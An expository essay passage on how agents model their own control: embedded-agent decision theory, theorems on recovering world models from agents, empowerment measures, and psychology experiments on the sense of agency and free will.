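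(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1%

Going right therefore appears to be worth about 0.1, so the agent goes left. If it treated the action as an intervention, it would value going right at 9.9. The same thing can happen tomorrow if the agent also has hypotheses in which it first goes right tomorrow.

Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge such traps, and note that agents without a self-model can also hold a fixed belief that any change will be disastrous. They also prove that, outside simple repeated games, any set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium if the agents hold suitable beliefs. Exploration would help, though it carries risks.

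In both the copy example and the prize-and-frog game, an agent learns from its own move by making an assumption about where that move came from. The agent with a copy correctly assumes that one program produced both players' moves, but the model in the frog game wrongly assumes that someone who could see the prize picked the box. If the model had started with the hypothesis "I can't see the prize" and found out that it was true, it would have learned nothing from its pick about where the prize was.

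A correct self-model is not always enough, however. After long cooperation, an agent may be almost certain that both players will cooperate, while still assigning a small probability either to both defecting or to being the only one to defect. In the first case it expects a payoff of 1 from defecting, and in the second it expects 3. As that probability shrinks toward zero, both beliefs predict the observed play equally well, and an agent that never defects gets no evidence about which is right.

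Meulemans and colleagues say their approach avoids logical counterfactuals because the agent only has to infer which universe it is probably in. But for actions the agent never takes, what it infers still depends on assumptions that its experience doesn't test. They also call interventions artificial for an agent that is part of its world, which seems too strong because their own agents can fall into a trap that an intervention would get them out of.

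### Computing power and trained systems

None of these agents could run on a real computer. They differ in what they would need:

| Design | Beliefs about its own actions | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None | Unlimited computation and planning |
| Joint AIXI | In one model with percepts | The same, with no correct hypothesis about itself |
| Self-AIXI | In a separate model | Unlimited computation for its two models, one step of lookahead, and an oracle if it is to have a correct hypothesis about itself |
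| Embedded agent with a reflective oracle | In one model with percepts | Any number of questions to the oracle, and unlimited planning |
| Embedded agent with a reflective universal inductor | In one model with percepts | A limited number of questions for each action, and limited lookahead |

The reflective universal inductor is Meulemans and colleagues' alternative to the reflective oracle. It answers questions only about the agent's own predictions and ignores programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle may assign them arbitrary outputs. But it requires all the agents that use it to start with the same prior. With either the inductor or the reflective oracle, agents can predict one another consistently only if they all consult the same oracle, so part of their agreement is built in.

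Like the embedded agents, language models predict a single stream that contains both what they write and what they receive, and they estimate conditional probabilities instead of the effects of interventions. This is one reason Meulemans and colleagues have their agents treat actions as evidence. But developers train language models on batches of examples, not by exact updating over a lifetime, and the models probably lack a grain of truth. The convergence theorems therefore don't apply to them.

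The worked example still suggests measuring how often copies of one model match each other's cooperation and how often they match each other's defection. With those payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile if the partner will match either move more than three-quarters of the time. The overall rate of agreement can be misleading, because two unrelated models that each defect in 95% of rounds will agree in about 90% of them, even though each has only a 5% chance of cooperating when the other does.

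Even when two agents are exact copies, one's action may provide no evidence about what the other will do. Suppose two copies of a language model choose their words using separate random numbers, and each already correctly predicts that it cooperates half the time in this situation. Whatever one copy does, the chance that the other cooperates is still 50%. A model's action is evidence about its copy's action only if the model was uncertain about its own tendencies, or if the two runs share their random numbers.

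## How an agent learns what it controls

AIXI and its relatives begin with a list of hypotheses about their environment, but most trained systems don't. A neural network that learns by trial and error may turn each observation and goal into an action without any component that looks like a world model. Two theorems from Google DeepMind show that if such a system does well on enough different tasks, an observer can still extract a world model from its behavior.

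### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied an agent that is told how its environment has changed and then makes one decision from partial information. The changes are interventions on the environment, or random mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, then in almost every environment, an observer who knows what the agent values and sees only its choices can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's success.

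The corridor robot's choices can reveal a probability. Its camera is broken, and an experimenter who knows the travel times wants to find out how often days are busy. She announces that with probability q she will make the next day quiet, and that otherwise she will leave it alone. Left is faster on average if the chance of a busy day is below 1/3, so a robot that always chooses well will switch from right to left when the chance falls past that point. If it switches when q passes 1/3, two-thirds of the original chance of a busy day must equal 1/3, so the original chance was 1/2. The proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole model.

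If the agent's expected score is at most δ below the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose approximately well after any of these changes. The recovery result excludes finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of the outcomes and not their average, so an agent that maximizes the average never has to react to it.

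However, the theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, as the robot's turn doesn't affect what kind of day it is. The model it recovers therefore describes how the environment works and not what the agent does to it. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to other tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan proved such an extension for sequences of decisions in 2025, as Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*

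### Reading a model off an agent's goals and choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal directly with the effects of actions. They recover P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change.
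- The agent has at least two actions, and its history and goal determine which one it takes.
- Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences.
- On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The observer's estimate of P then has an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action works 90% of the time, and the agent can pursue goals with 101 subgoals but succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent. The error in its model's estimate of that 90% is at most √(0.18/50), or 6 percentage points. Even an unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it can pursue goals with enough subgoals. It may still know little about rare events, because a small absolute error can be large compared with a tiny probability.

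The procedure for recovering the model gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot is next to an elevator whose call button works 70% of the time, but we don't know that rate. The robot will press the button ten times, returning to it after each attempt. It can meet its goal either by turning on a red light and then getting the elevator more than r times, or by turning on a green light and then getting it at most r times. We repeat this with r rising from 0 to 10. The robot should switch from red to green at r = 7, because it has a 35% chance of getting the elevator at most six times and a 62% chance of getting it at most seven times. We can infer from the switch that the button works between about 65% and 74% of the time, and more presses would narrow the range.

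Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's last assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't extend to short-sighted agents, which care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that an optimal agent of this kind can choose in a way that reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. If one button works 70% of the time and another 20%, the agent presses the first, but it would do the same if the figures were 51% and 50%, so it needs to know only which button is better.

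### What the theorems leave out

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model. That is right if "model" means information that an observer could extract from the agent's policy. But an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also contain a model in this sense. As they acknowledge, their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan.

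The theorem also doesn't show that the agent models itself as part of the world. The action is an input to P, as it is to AIXI's environments, and P doesn't describe the program that selects the action. An agent could meet every condition of the theorem without being able to forecast its own choices. Copies of the agent would violate those conditions. If a second robot runs the same program and always receives the same goal, an action's consequences may depend on the goal, so no single table of probabilities describes the environment.

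In both theorems, the agent receives all the information it needs about its goal and situation. Yamin and colleagues removed part of that information. In their test environment, ForkWorld, a corridor leads to a fork, and the agent's goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying one. Yamin and colleagues proved that if two environments require different actions in the same state, any agent close enough to optimal in both must reach that state with different memory contents in each.

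Their trained agents succeeded at these rates:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Short window of recent states and actions | 88% |
| Recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step | 75–78% |
| Recurrent network that is told whether the controls are swapped | 78% |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |

An agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by guessing. It did worse because its training gave it contradictory signals about the fork, where it often failed to choose a direction before time ran out. The recurrent network did no better when it was given information about the controls, so its failures probably came from imperfect training rather than missing information.

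Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. After they had tried an arm and come back, it was right at least 97% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for the agent without memory.

A second theorem shows that an observer can decode the local effects of each action from an agent's memory, provided the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve certain test goals. This condition already assumes most of the conclusion, since each test goal amounts to a question about the next state.

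The agent learns whether "up" moves it up by acting and seeing what happens. Although this is a fact about its own controls, the agent learns it the same way it would learn any other fact about its environment.

### Finding the controllable part of a picture

A robot with a camera receives pixels and has to work out which parts of the picture depend on its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes three kinds of prediction that come from one joint distribution over actions and observations. A policy predicts the action from the situation, and a forward model predicts what follows the action. An inverse dynamics model infers which action came between two successive observations, so it has to find something in the picture that responds to the action.

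*Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo et al., 2018) uses inverse dynamics to locate the player's character in Atari games. In Freeway, for example, the player moves a chicken across a road full of cars. The network compares two successive frames, divided into a 9 × 9 grid, and predicts the action taken between them. It has a fixed amount of attention to distribute over the 81 cells, so it learns to focus mostly on the chicken, although no label marks the chicken as important. In four games where Choi and colleagues checked, the network's estimate was typically one or two cells from the character's true position. The method has trouble when actions have no effect, such as in the middle of a jump.

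Choi and colleagues then gave a learning agent a bonus for taking its character to places it had rarely visited. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the bonus raised one standard learner's score from 13 to 6,635 and another's from 29 to 11,618. These were leading results in 2018 but are now mainly of historical interest. The first learner scored almost the same, 6,600, when given the character's true position, so errors in the estimated position did little harm in that game. In Private Eye, however, using the true position raised the score from 5,316 to 24,296. The bonus also depended on which room the character was in and how much reward it had collected, so the scores don't show how much locating the character helped by itself.

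Inverse dynamics can fail to separate an action's causes from its effects, because both help to identify the action. The corridor robot turns right exactly when there is a cart, so a network trained on the robot's log could identify every turn from the cart, which the robot doesn't control. Choosing actions at random during training would prevent this, because each action would then work like an intervention.

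Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, look for parts of the world that an agent can change one at a time. Their network compresses each picture into a few numbers, called features, and learns a separate policy for each one. It scores an action by its selectivity for feature k:

selectivity = (change in feature k) / (total change in all features)

An action that changes one feature by 3 and another by 1 has a selectivity of 3/4 for the first. Training adjusts the policies and the features together to raise selectivity, while keeping enough information in the features to reconstruct the image. In a small world where four actions push a square around, the network learned features for the square's horizontal and vertical position without being given either.

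A follow-up, *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), obtained the same result when up to half of the agent's actions failed or were replaced by random ones. It also recovered all four coordinates in a world with two movable digits. These worlds always contained the same objects. A real kitchen might contain no cup or several, so Bengio and colleagues' method would have no fixed feature for a cup's position.

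### What matters but is out of reach

The corridor robot can't move the cart, but it needs to know whether the cart is there. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested whether different ways of training a network preserve such information. ("Exogenous" means that the agent's actions have no effect on the feature.) Each picture had a predictable background and a patch in one corner that was either on or off, at random. The agent earned a reward if its action matched the patch. Pendharkar then checked how often a simple classifier could read the patch's state from the network's internal representation:

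| What the network learned to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predict its own next representation | 51% |
| The same, given the action | 52% |
| The same, and also infer the action | 52% |
| Infer the action, with random actions | 52% |
| Redraw the picture | 100% |
| Predict its next representation, with reward labels | 100% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The patch was easy to see, but the first four objectives did not train the network to keep it, because the patch neither helped to predict the next picture nor responded to the agent. Making the basic predictive network's representation 64 times larger barely helped. Redrawing the picture preserved the patch along with every irrelevant detail, whereas reward labels preserved only what affected the reward. Labeling 2% of the steps was enough to raise accuracy to 77%.

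Pendharkar built these small worlds to show that the loss can happen, not to measure how common it is. The worlds also show that random actions can lead the network to discard the cart, even though the same actions keep inverse dynamics from mistaking it for something the robot controls. A robot therefore needs a second source of training, such as rewards, to learn about things it must react to but can't change.

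### Measuring control in bits

Knowing what an agent controls doesn't tell us how much control it has. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. Channel capacity comes from communication theory, where it is the most information a noisy line can carry. Here the agent's action A is the message sent, and the later state S′ is the message received:

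Empowerment = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing A

I(A; S′) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the later state reveals about the action. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains that we can also write it using entropy H, which measures uncertainty in bits:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The first term is high when many different outcomes are possible. The second subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know the action, which is the part the agent doesn't control.

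An agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right. In an open cell, its four moves lead to four different cells. If it chooses each move a quarter of the time, the outcome has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing the move removes all of this uncertainty, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves are blocked. By the usual convention, which *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes, a blocked move leaves the agent where it is, so there are three possible outcomes and the empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

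By the same convention, an agent beside a wall but away from the corners has 2 bits, as many as in the open. It can no longer move in one direction, but it gains a way to stay put.

Now suppose the floor of the open cell is slippery, and one time in five the agent moves in a random direction instead of the one it chose. It then goes the intended way 85% of the time and each other way 5% of the time. Knowing the action leaves 0.85 bits of uncertainty about which way the agent moves, so empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.15. If every move were random, empowerment would be zero, although the agent would still move constantly. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes a similar point about systems with only one available action, such as a leaf carried along by a river. Their empowerment is always zero, however much they move.

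Empowerment measured over several steps depends on whether the agent has to fix its actions in advance. McCarthy and Hayes's two definitions of "can" differ in much the same way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on what has happened so far, which can raise the measured empowerment but never lower it.

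Empowerment concerns what an agent could do, so the distribution of actions that maximizes it doesn't predict what the agent will do. On a quiet day, the corridor robot has 1 bit of empowerment at the junction, even though it will certainly turn left.

An agent's estimate of its empowerment can be wrong. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. Suppose a robot gets one attempt at a four-digit lock, and the only outcome we measure is whether the door opens. Its objective empowerment is 1 bit, because one code opens the door and the others don't. If the robot believes every code is equally likely to work, its subjective empowerment is zero, because it expects a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the door whichever code it enters.

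The measure also depends on what counts as an outcome. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that an agent's influence counts only if the agent can observe it. The corridor robot would get no credit for delaying people behind it, where its camera can't see them. If outcomes vary continuously, we have to choose a resolution or a level of noise, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains. A robot that can stop anywhere along a meter of track scores about 6.6 bits if we measure its position to the nearest centimeter, and about 10 if we measure to the nearest millimeter.

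Empowerment measures how much control an agent has, in bits, but not which action has which effect. Swapping the effects of "up" and "down" in ForkWorld leaves an agent's objective empowerment unchanged but reverses what it should do, so a self-model needs a table of each action's effects as well as the agent's empowerment.

### Empowerment and language models

Researchers have used the measure to train assistants that don't have to guess what a person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable part of a program. If a language model can easily predict the next lines, the programmer's choice of them carries little information, so the assistant writes them. It stops where the text becomes hard to predict and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

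*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a related measure of capability, "effective empowerment". It is the average mutual information between an agent's actions and later states under the agent's actual policy, with no maximization. This is easier to estimate, but it can undervalue a competent agent. The corridor robot always makes the same turn in the same situation, so its action carries no information once the situation is known, and its effective empowerment is zero. A robot that sometimes took the slower corridor would score higher.

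Increasing one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of a bystander whose actions lead to several states when there is no assistant, but to only one once the assistant is helping another person. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that the standard measure gives no way to combine the empowerment of several people, and that it ignores the limits of human reasoning and whether people can achieve their goals.

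*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) accepts that empowerment distinguishes control from luck, but considers it unsuitable for measuring what a person has lost. Suppose a patient can reach a hospital or stay at home, and someone closes the road to the hospital but opens roads to three identical parking lots. Her empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2, even though she can no longer get treatment. This is a serious objection to making empowerment an assistant's only goal, but it matters less for measuring how much an agent can influence.

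### Agents as systems that would adapt

An agent also has to respond to its surroundings. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) measures this by reversing the channel used to measure empowerment, so that an agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment over the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents by one kind of responsiveness, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

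In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it chooses left, 30%. Suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips the other way 75% of the time, and let it learn about the change. Choosing left now gives the 70% chance, so a mouse that wants the cheese starts choosing left. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change shape if someone widened the pipe.

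Further experiments can reveal the mouse's goal. If we make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to react to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that such experiments can identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. Their proof assumes that agents learn of each change and respond optimally, and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism involved. If a real animal or program fails to adapt, it might only mean that it didn't notice the change.

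Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what we include in the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat keeps switching it on in the cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would adapt if actions had different effects, but the finished policy usually won't. ForkWorld's agents with memory are an exception, because they can discover swapped controls and adjust even after training has ended.

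A system that adapts in this way must contain some information about its influence, because otherwise a change in that influence couldn't change its behavior. It may need very little. The mouse only has to know which choice is more likely to get it the cheese, whereas Richens and Everitt's agents needed a full causal model because they had to cope with every possible change. Neither system has to represent itself as an agent.

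The information may also be outside the machine. When workers remove the floor from the right corridor, the corridor robot doesn't adapt until someone corrects its table. Then it compares the new figures and avoids that corridor, even on busy days. A robot with a circuit that steers right whenever it detects a cart has no table to correct, so it will drive into the hole unless an engineer rewires it.

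## How the human idea of will compares with a machine's self-model

A robot can tell its own movements from a shove by checking which commands it sent to its motors. People can usually tell just as quickly whether they raised an arm or somebody else raised it. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, the experience of causing one's own actions and, through them, outside events. Their experiments show what evidence people use to judge what they did, and how those judgments go wrong.

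### The comparator model

The best-known explanation came from research on how the brain controls movement. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, describe how it would apply to someone who wants to turn on a light:

1. She has a goal, which is to see the light come on.
2. Her brain works backward from the goal to a motor command, such as the one for pressing the switch.
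3. It sends the command to her muscles and keeps a copy.
4. Before she moves, it uses the copy to predict what she will see and feel.
5. It compares this prediction with what her senses report. If they match, she feels that she turned on the light. If the light stays off or comes on in the wrong color, the feeling is weaker.

The comparator model is named after the comparison in the last step. It would explain why people can hardly tickle themselves, since the brain can predict the touch and dampen the sensation. Nezu, Fujino and colleagues (2026) warn in *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* that other processes may also contribute, including how people interpret the touch afterwards.

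The psychologist Christopher Frith used the model to explain why some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force controls their movements or thoughts. If the brain fails to predict the results of its own commands, the person's own acts will seem foreign. The explanation works better for movements than for thoughts. Lukitsch (2025) points out in *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* that predicting a thought arguably means already thinking it, so there would be nothing left to compare. Lukitsch defends a revised version in which the sense of agency comes from gradually reducing errors, which can happen in a train of thought as well as in a movement.

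### Judging by the result

People normally choose movements that they expect to work, so the goal and the prediction match. The brain might therefore skip the prediction and compare the result directly with the goal. Schreiner and colleagues call this the ideomotor model, and they designed two experiments in which its predictions differ from those of the comparator model.

In each experiment, 16 people moved a pen across a tablet, aiming a quick straight stroke at a target on a screen. A cover hid their arms, and the cursor was invisible during the stroke. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the computer sometimes showed the wrong color. After some of the strokes, the participants rated how responsible they felt for the color, from 0 (no control) to 100 (full control). The two models predict these ratings:

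| Stroke | Color shown | Comparator model | Ideomotor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Green | High | High |
| Hit | Red (false) | Low | Low |
| Near miss | Green (false) | Low | High |
| Near miss | Red | High | Low |

The ratings followed the color. In the first experiment, the fitted coefficient was 10.4 for a green target and −1.9 for a truthful color, the opposite direction from the comparator model's prediction. In the second experiment, the figures were 19.3 for hits and 0.6 for the closest misses. Every comparison favored the ideomotor model by a factor of more than 10⁹⁰.

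Those enormous factors compare the two models only as Schreiner and colleagues set them up. The researchers assumed that the brain can predict a miss, but 69% of the strokes in the first experiment and 76% in the second missed. Participants who missed that often without seeing the cursor may not have known when they were missing. If their brains predicted a hit every time, the comparator model would also imply that a green target should feel like their own doing.

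Schreiner and colleagues reply that this defense would make the comparator model almost impossible to refute. They also found the same pattern for misses of up to 120 pixels, and the evidence was about 14 to 1 against any effect of distance on the ratings. This is a good reply to the view that precise predictions produce the sense of agency. But a green target was also good news, and people like to take credit for good news. Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments can't separate this bias from a comparison with the goal.

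Other studies show that people judge their own actions by the results. Typists accept responsibility for errors that someone secretly inserted into their text. When a computer ignores any keypress that would move a dot away from its target, people report more control over the dot, although they have less.

*Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that point the other way. In one, people steered a cursor toward falling targets while the experimenters disturbed the cursor or faked extra hits. The participants' ratings depended more on how well the cursor responded to them than on how many targets they appeared to hit.

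Charalampaki and colleagues tested 40 people with a virtual ball-throwing game. In each pair of throws, the computer altered either the picture of one arm movement or the flight of one ball. The participants then picked the throw they had controlled and rated their confidence. Their confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well for movements and for balls, but those who did well on one were not especially good at the other. This suggests that people judge control over their bodies and control over outside events by partly separate processes.

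The conflicting results make most sense if people combine several kinds of evidence and give more weight to whichever is most reliable at the time. Nezu and colleagues call this view cue integration. Schreiner and colleagues' participants could see neither their arms nor the cursor, so they had little evidence except the color.

### Time as a measure of agency

Ratings depend on how people understand the question, so many researchers have preferred an indirect measure called intentional binding. *Beyond the "urge to move"* describes the procedure, in which participants watch a clock and report when they pressed a key or heard a tone. If the key produces the tone, they report the press as later, and the tone as earlier, than when each happens alone. In the early experiments this didn't happen when someone else moved the participant's finger, or when a magnetic pulse to the brain made it twitch.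 The shorter perceived interval therefore looked like a sign that the person had acted intentionally.

Later experiments cast doubt on this. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) reports a virtual-reality test in which some volunteers kept their hand still but saw a virtual hand press a button and felt the button against their finger. The interval shrank as much as when they pressed the button themselves. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (2024), Kong, Aberkane and colleagues made voluntary movements, passive movements and outside events about equally predictable. Both kinds of movement shortened the interval compared with the outside events, but voluntary movements shortened it no more than passive ones.

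*The sense of agency in near and far space* (Kong, Vernet and Farnè, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which people lit a virtual bulb either by pressing a button themselves or by having an experimenter push their finger down on it. The evidence favored no difference between the two conditions by about 9 to 1 when the bulb was near and 4 to 1 when it was far away. Another virtual-reality study, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, found that the longer delays seemed to shrink more after passive movements than after active ones. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no correlation between the strength of temporal binding, the perceived shortening of the delay between an action and its result, and how much agency people reported.

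The effect probably shows that the brain groups events it expects to go together. A robot could do this too, by learning that a light usually follows a button press, without tracking who pressed the button.

### Feeling responsible for someone else's act

In *Apparent Mental Causation*, the psychologists Wegner and Wheatley (1999) argue that people infer that they caused an action in much the same way that they infer one billiard ball moved another. In their example, you look at a tree on a windless day, think that a certain branch is about to move, and see it move. If this kept happening, you would start to feel that you were moving the branch. The feeling arises only if the thought comes shortly before the movement and matches it, and there is no other obvious cause, such as a passing lumberjack.

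An experiment with 51 students tested the importance of timing. Each student sat opposite a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. Both rested their fingers on a board mounted on a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small toys, stopping every 30 seconds or so. The student heard words such as "swan" through headphones. On some trials the partner had instructions to stop the cursor on the swan. Students rated each stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

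*Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (Shepherd, 2015) reports that forced stops received an average rating of 44 when the student had heard the matching word 30 seconds earlier, and 60 when the word came 5 seconds earlier. Stops that the partner left to the student averaged 56. The students' fingers were on the board throughout, so a rating of 60 may partly reflect a movement that two people seemed to make together. But this can't explain the 16-point difference, because the students' fingers were on the board in both cases.

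In a later experiment, participants looked in a mirror while someone behind them put gloved hands where the participants' own would have been. Those who heard each movement announced rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing. Both ratings are below the middle of the scale, so the announcements made people feel somewhat more control without convincing them that they were moving the arms. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* lists many later studies that found similar effects in other settings, such as stopping a moving square.

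People also fail to recognize their own acts. Wegner and Wheatley describe an experiment in which a partner placed his fingers on top of a student's, over keys marked "yes" and "no". The student had to sense the partner's tiny muscle movements and press the answers for him. The students answered 87% of the easy questions correctly. They credited the partner with 37% of the influence on the answers, although he had not heard the questions.

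### Whether intentions cause acts

These experiments show that people can feel responsible for things they didn't do and fail to recognize their own actions. Wegner and Wheatley conclude more broadly that the feeling of will may correspond only weakly, or not at all, to what causes an action. An unconscious process might produce both the thought and the act, just as the kind of day determines both the corridor robot's turn and its travel time.

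But the experiments didn't test whether intentions cause acts. In the forced trials, the experimenters changed what the student was thinking and arranged the stop themselves. To test that, they would have had to change an intention and see whether the act changed. In a later summary, Wegner described the feeling of will as a sign that we think we caused an act, not as a perception of how the act came about. That seems right, but intentions could still usually cause acts.

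Shepherd compares these errors with optical illusions, which don't show that eyesight is generally unreliable. He suggests that the experience of acting helps people notice large mistakes and change their plans. It can do that without including the details of every muscle movement.

Wegner and Wheatley also relied on experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they liked and to note when they first felt the urge. Electrical activity in the brain began to build up about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported that the urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain had started to decide before people were aware of it.

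According to later research that Shepherd discusses, the build-up may be random activity that happens to precede many spontaneous movements. In another study, an expert meditator felt the urge and then waited up to three seconds before moving. This suggests that the activity prepares an urge rather than a decision, though the result comes from only one person. Even if every decision has earlier causes, the decision may still affect what a person does, just as the corridor robot's comparison of travel times turns its wheels even though the camera image determines that comparison.

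### A simulated sense of control

Engineers have built artificial agents that compare their intended and actual movements. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated agent that steers a falling spaceship left or right past obstacles while sideways drift pushes it off course. Colored borders mark some of the drift in advance.

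The agent has two levels of control. The lower level makes quick corrections and rates how closely each movement matches the intended one. The higher level chooses a strategy, such as passing an obstacle on the left, and has its own rating, which changes more slowly. Every 50 milliseconds, the higher level's rating rises by 0.1 if the lower level's rating is above it, and falls by 0.1 if the lower level's rating is more than 0.1 below it. If the higher level's rating drops below a threshold, the agent tries another strategy.

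Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the higher level's rating is 0.8, and strong drift holds the lower level's rating at 0.3. The higher level's rating falls to 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and then 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the agent changes its strategy after a fifth of a second. A brief gust would not have lowered the higher level's rating enough to cause this change.

Kahl and colleagues ran 60 simulations, one for each combination of ten settings and six situations. The ratings tended to be lower before a change of strategy than after it. A higher threshold made the agent change strategy more often but didn't reduce crashes. The agent crashed least when it gave equal weight to its quick corrections and its strategy, but this is weak evidence because each combination was run only once. Kahl and colleagues don't claim that the agent experiences anything.

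The ratings helped the agent decide when to give up on a strategy, but they don't measure the agent's influence. If an autopilot took over and happened to fly where the agent intended, the lower level's rating would be high even though the agent's commands did nothing and its empowerment was zero. Judging control by whether things go as intended can therefore mislead a machine, just as it misled the people whose computer ignored their wrong keypresses.

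### Why choices seem undetermined

Mistakes about authorship don't explain why people think their choices could have gone either way, or that nothing settled them in advance. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, proposed that people think this because their models of themselves have gaps.

*Matter, Mind and Models* (Minsky, 1965) defines a model of something as whatever lets someone answer questions about it. A man can say how tall he is by consulting his model of himself. If someone asks what kind of thing he is, he has to describe that model, so he needs a model of his model. When he examines how his mind works, he finds that he knows the rules in some areas but not in others. He could attribute the rest to chance, but he dislikes being subject to chance as much as being controlled by rules. So he adds a third area, besides rules and chance, and calls it the will.

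The area for will stays empty because the man moves any regularity he notices in his behavior to the area with rules. He can therefore never say anything definite about his will. Minsky conjectured that people dislike the alternatives because they learn in childhood to resist anyone who forces them to do things, and later react the same way when told that laws control their behavior.

Minsky gave no evidence for this conjecture, but part of his theory doesn't depend on it. Any incomplete self-model will leave some of the agent's behavior unexplained. A machine with no dislike of chance could label that behavior "unknown". He expected that intelligent machines might be as confused and stubborn about free will as people are. That would require more than an incomplete self-model, such as learning from people who already believe in a will.

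Minsky also pointed out that a program can contain a complete description of itself and use it to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Such a program needn't have gaps in its self-model, but it still has to do the calculation.

Manuel and Lenore Blum make that calculation the center of their account in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022). They describe a theoretical machine with many specialized processors. At every tick of the machine's clock, the processors compete to place one small piece of information on a shared stage, and the machine broadcasts the winning piece to all of them. The machine consciously knows only what it has broadcast.

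When this machine plays chess, it may broadcast the question of which move to make, then a suggested move, then a likely reply. Until it finishes, it knows that it has several moves to choose from and that it will pick whichever it decides is best, but it doesn't know which one that is. Blum and Blum use three definitions:

- Free will is the ability to violate the laws of physics, so nothing has it.
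- The feeling of free will is the conscious thinking that goes on while the machine works out the consequences of its options.
- The exercise of free will is choosing the option that the machine believes is best.

Few compatibilists would accept the first definition, but the account of the feeling of free will doesn't depend on it. Lloyd traced that feeling to the unpredictability of decisions. Blum and Blum instead trace it to knowing that there are options and that choosing among them will take more thought. Their explanation seems better, because people can't predict their next hiccup either, yet they don't feel that they chose it.

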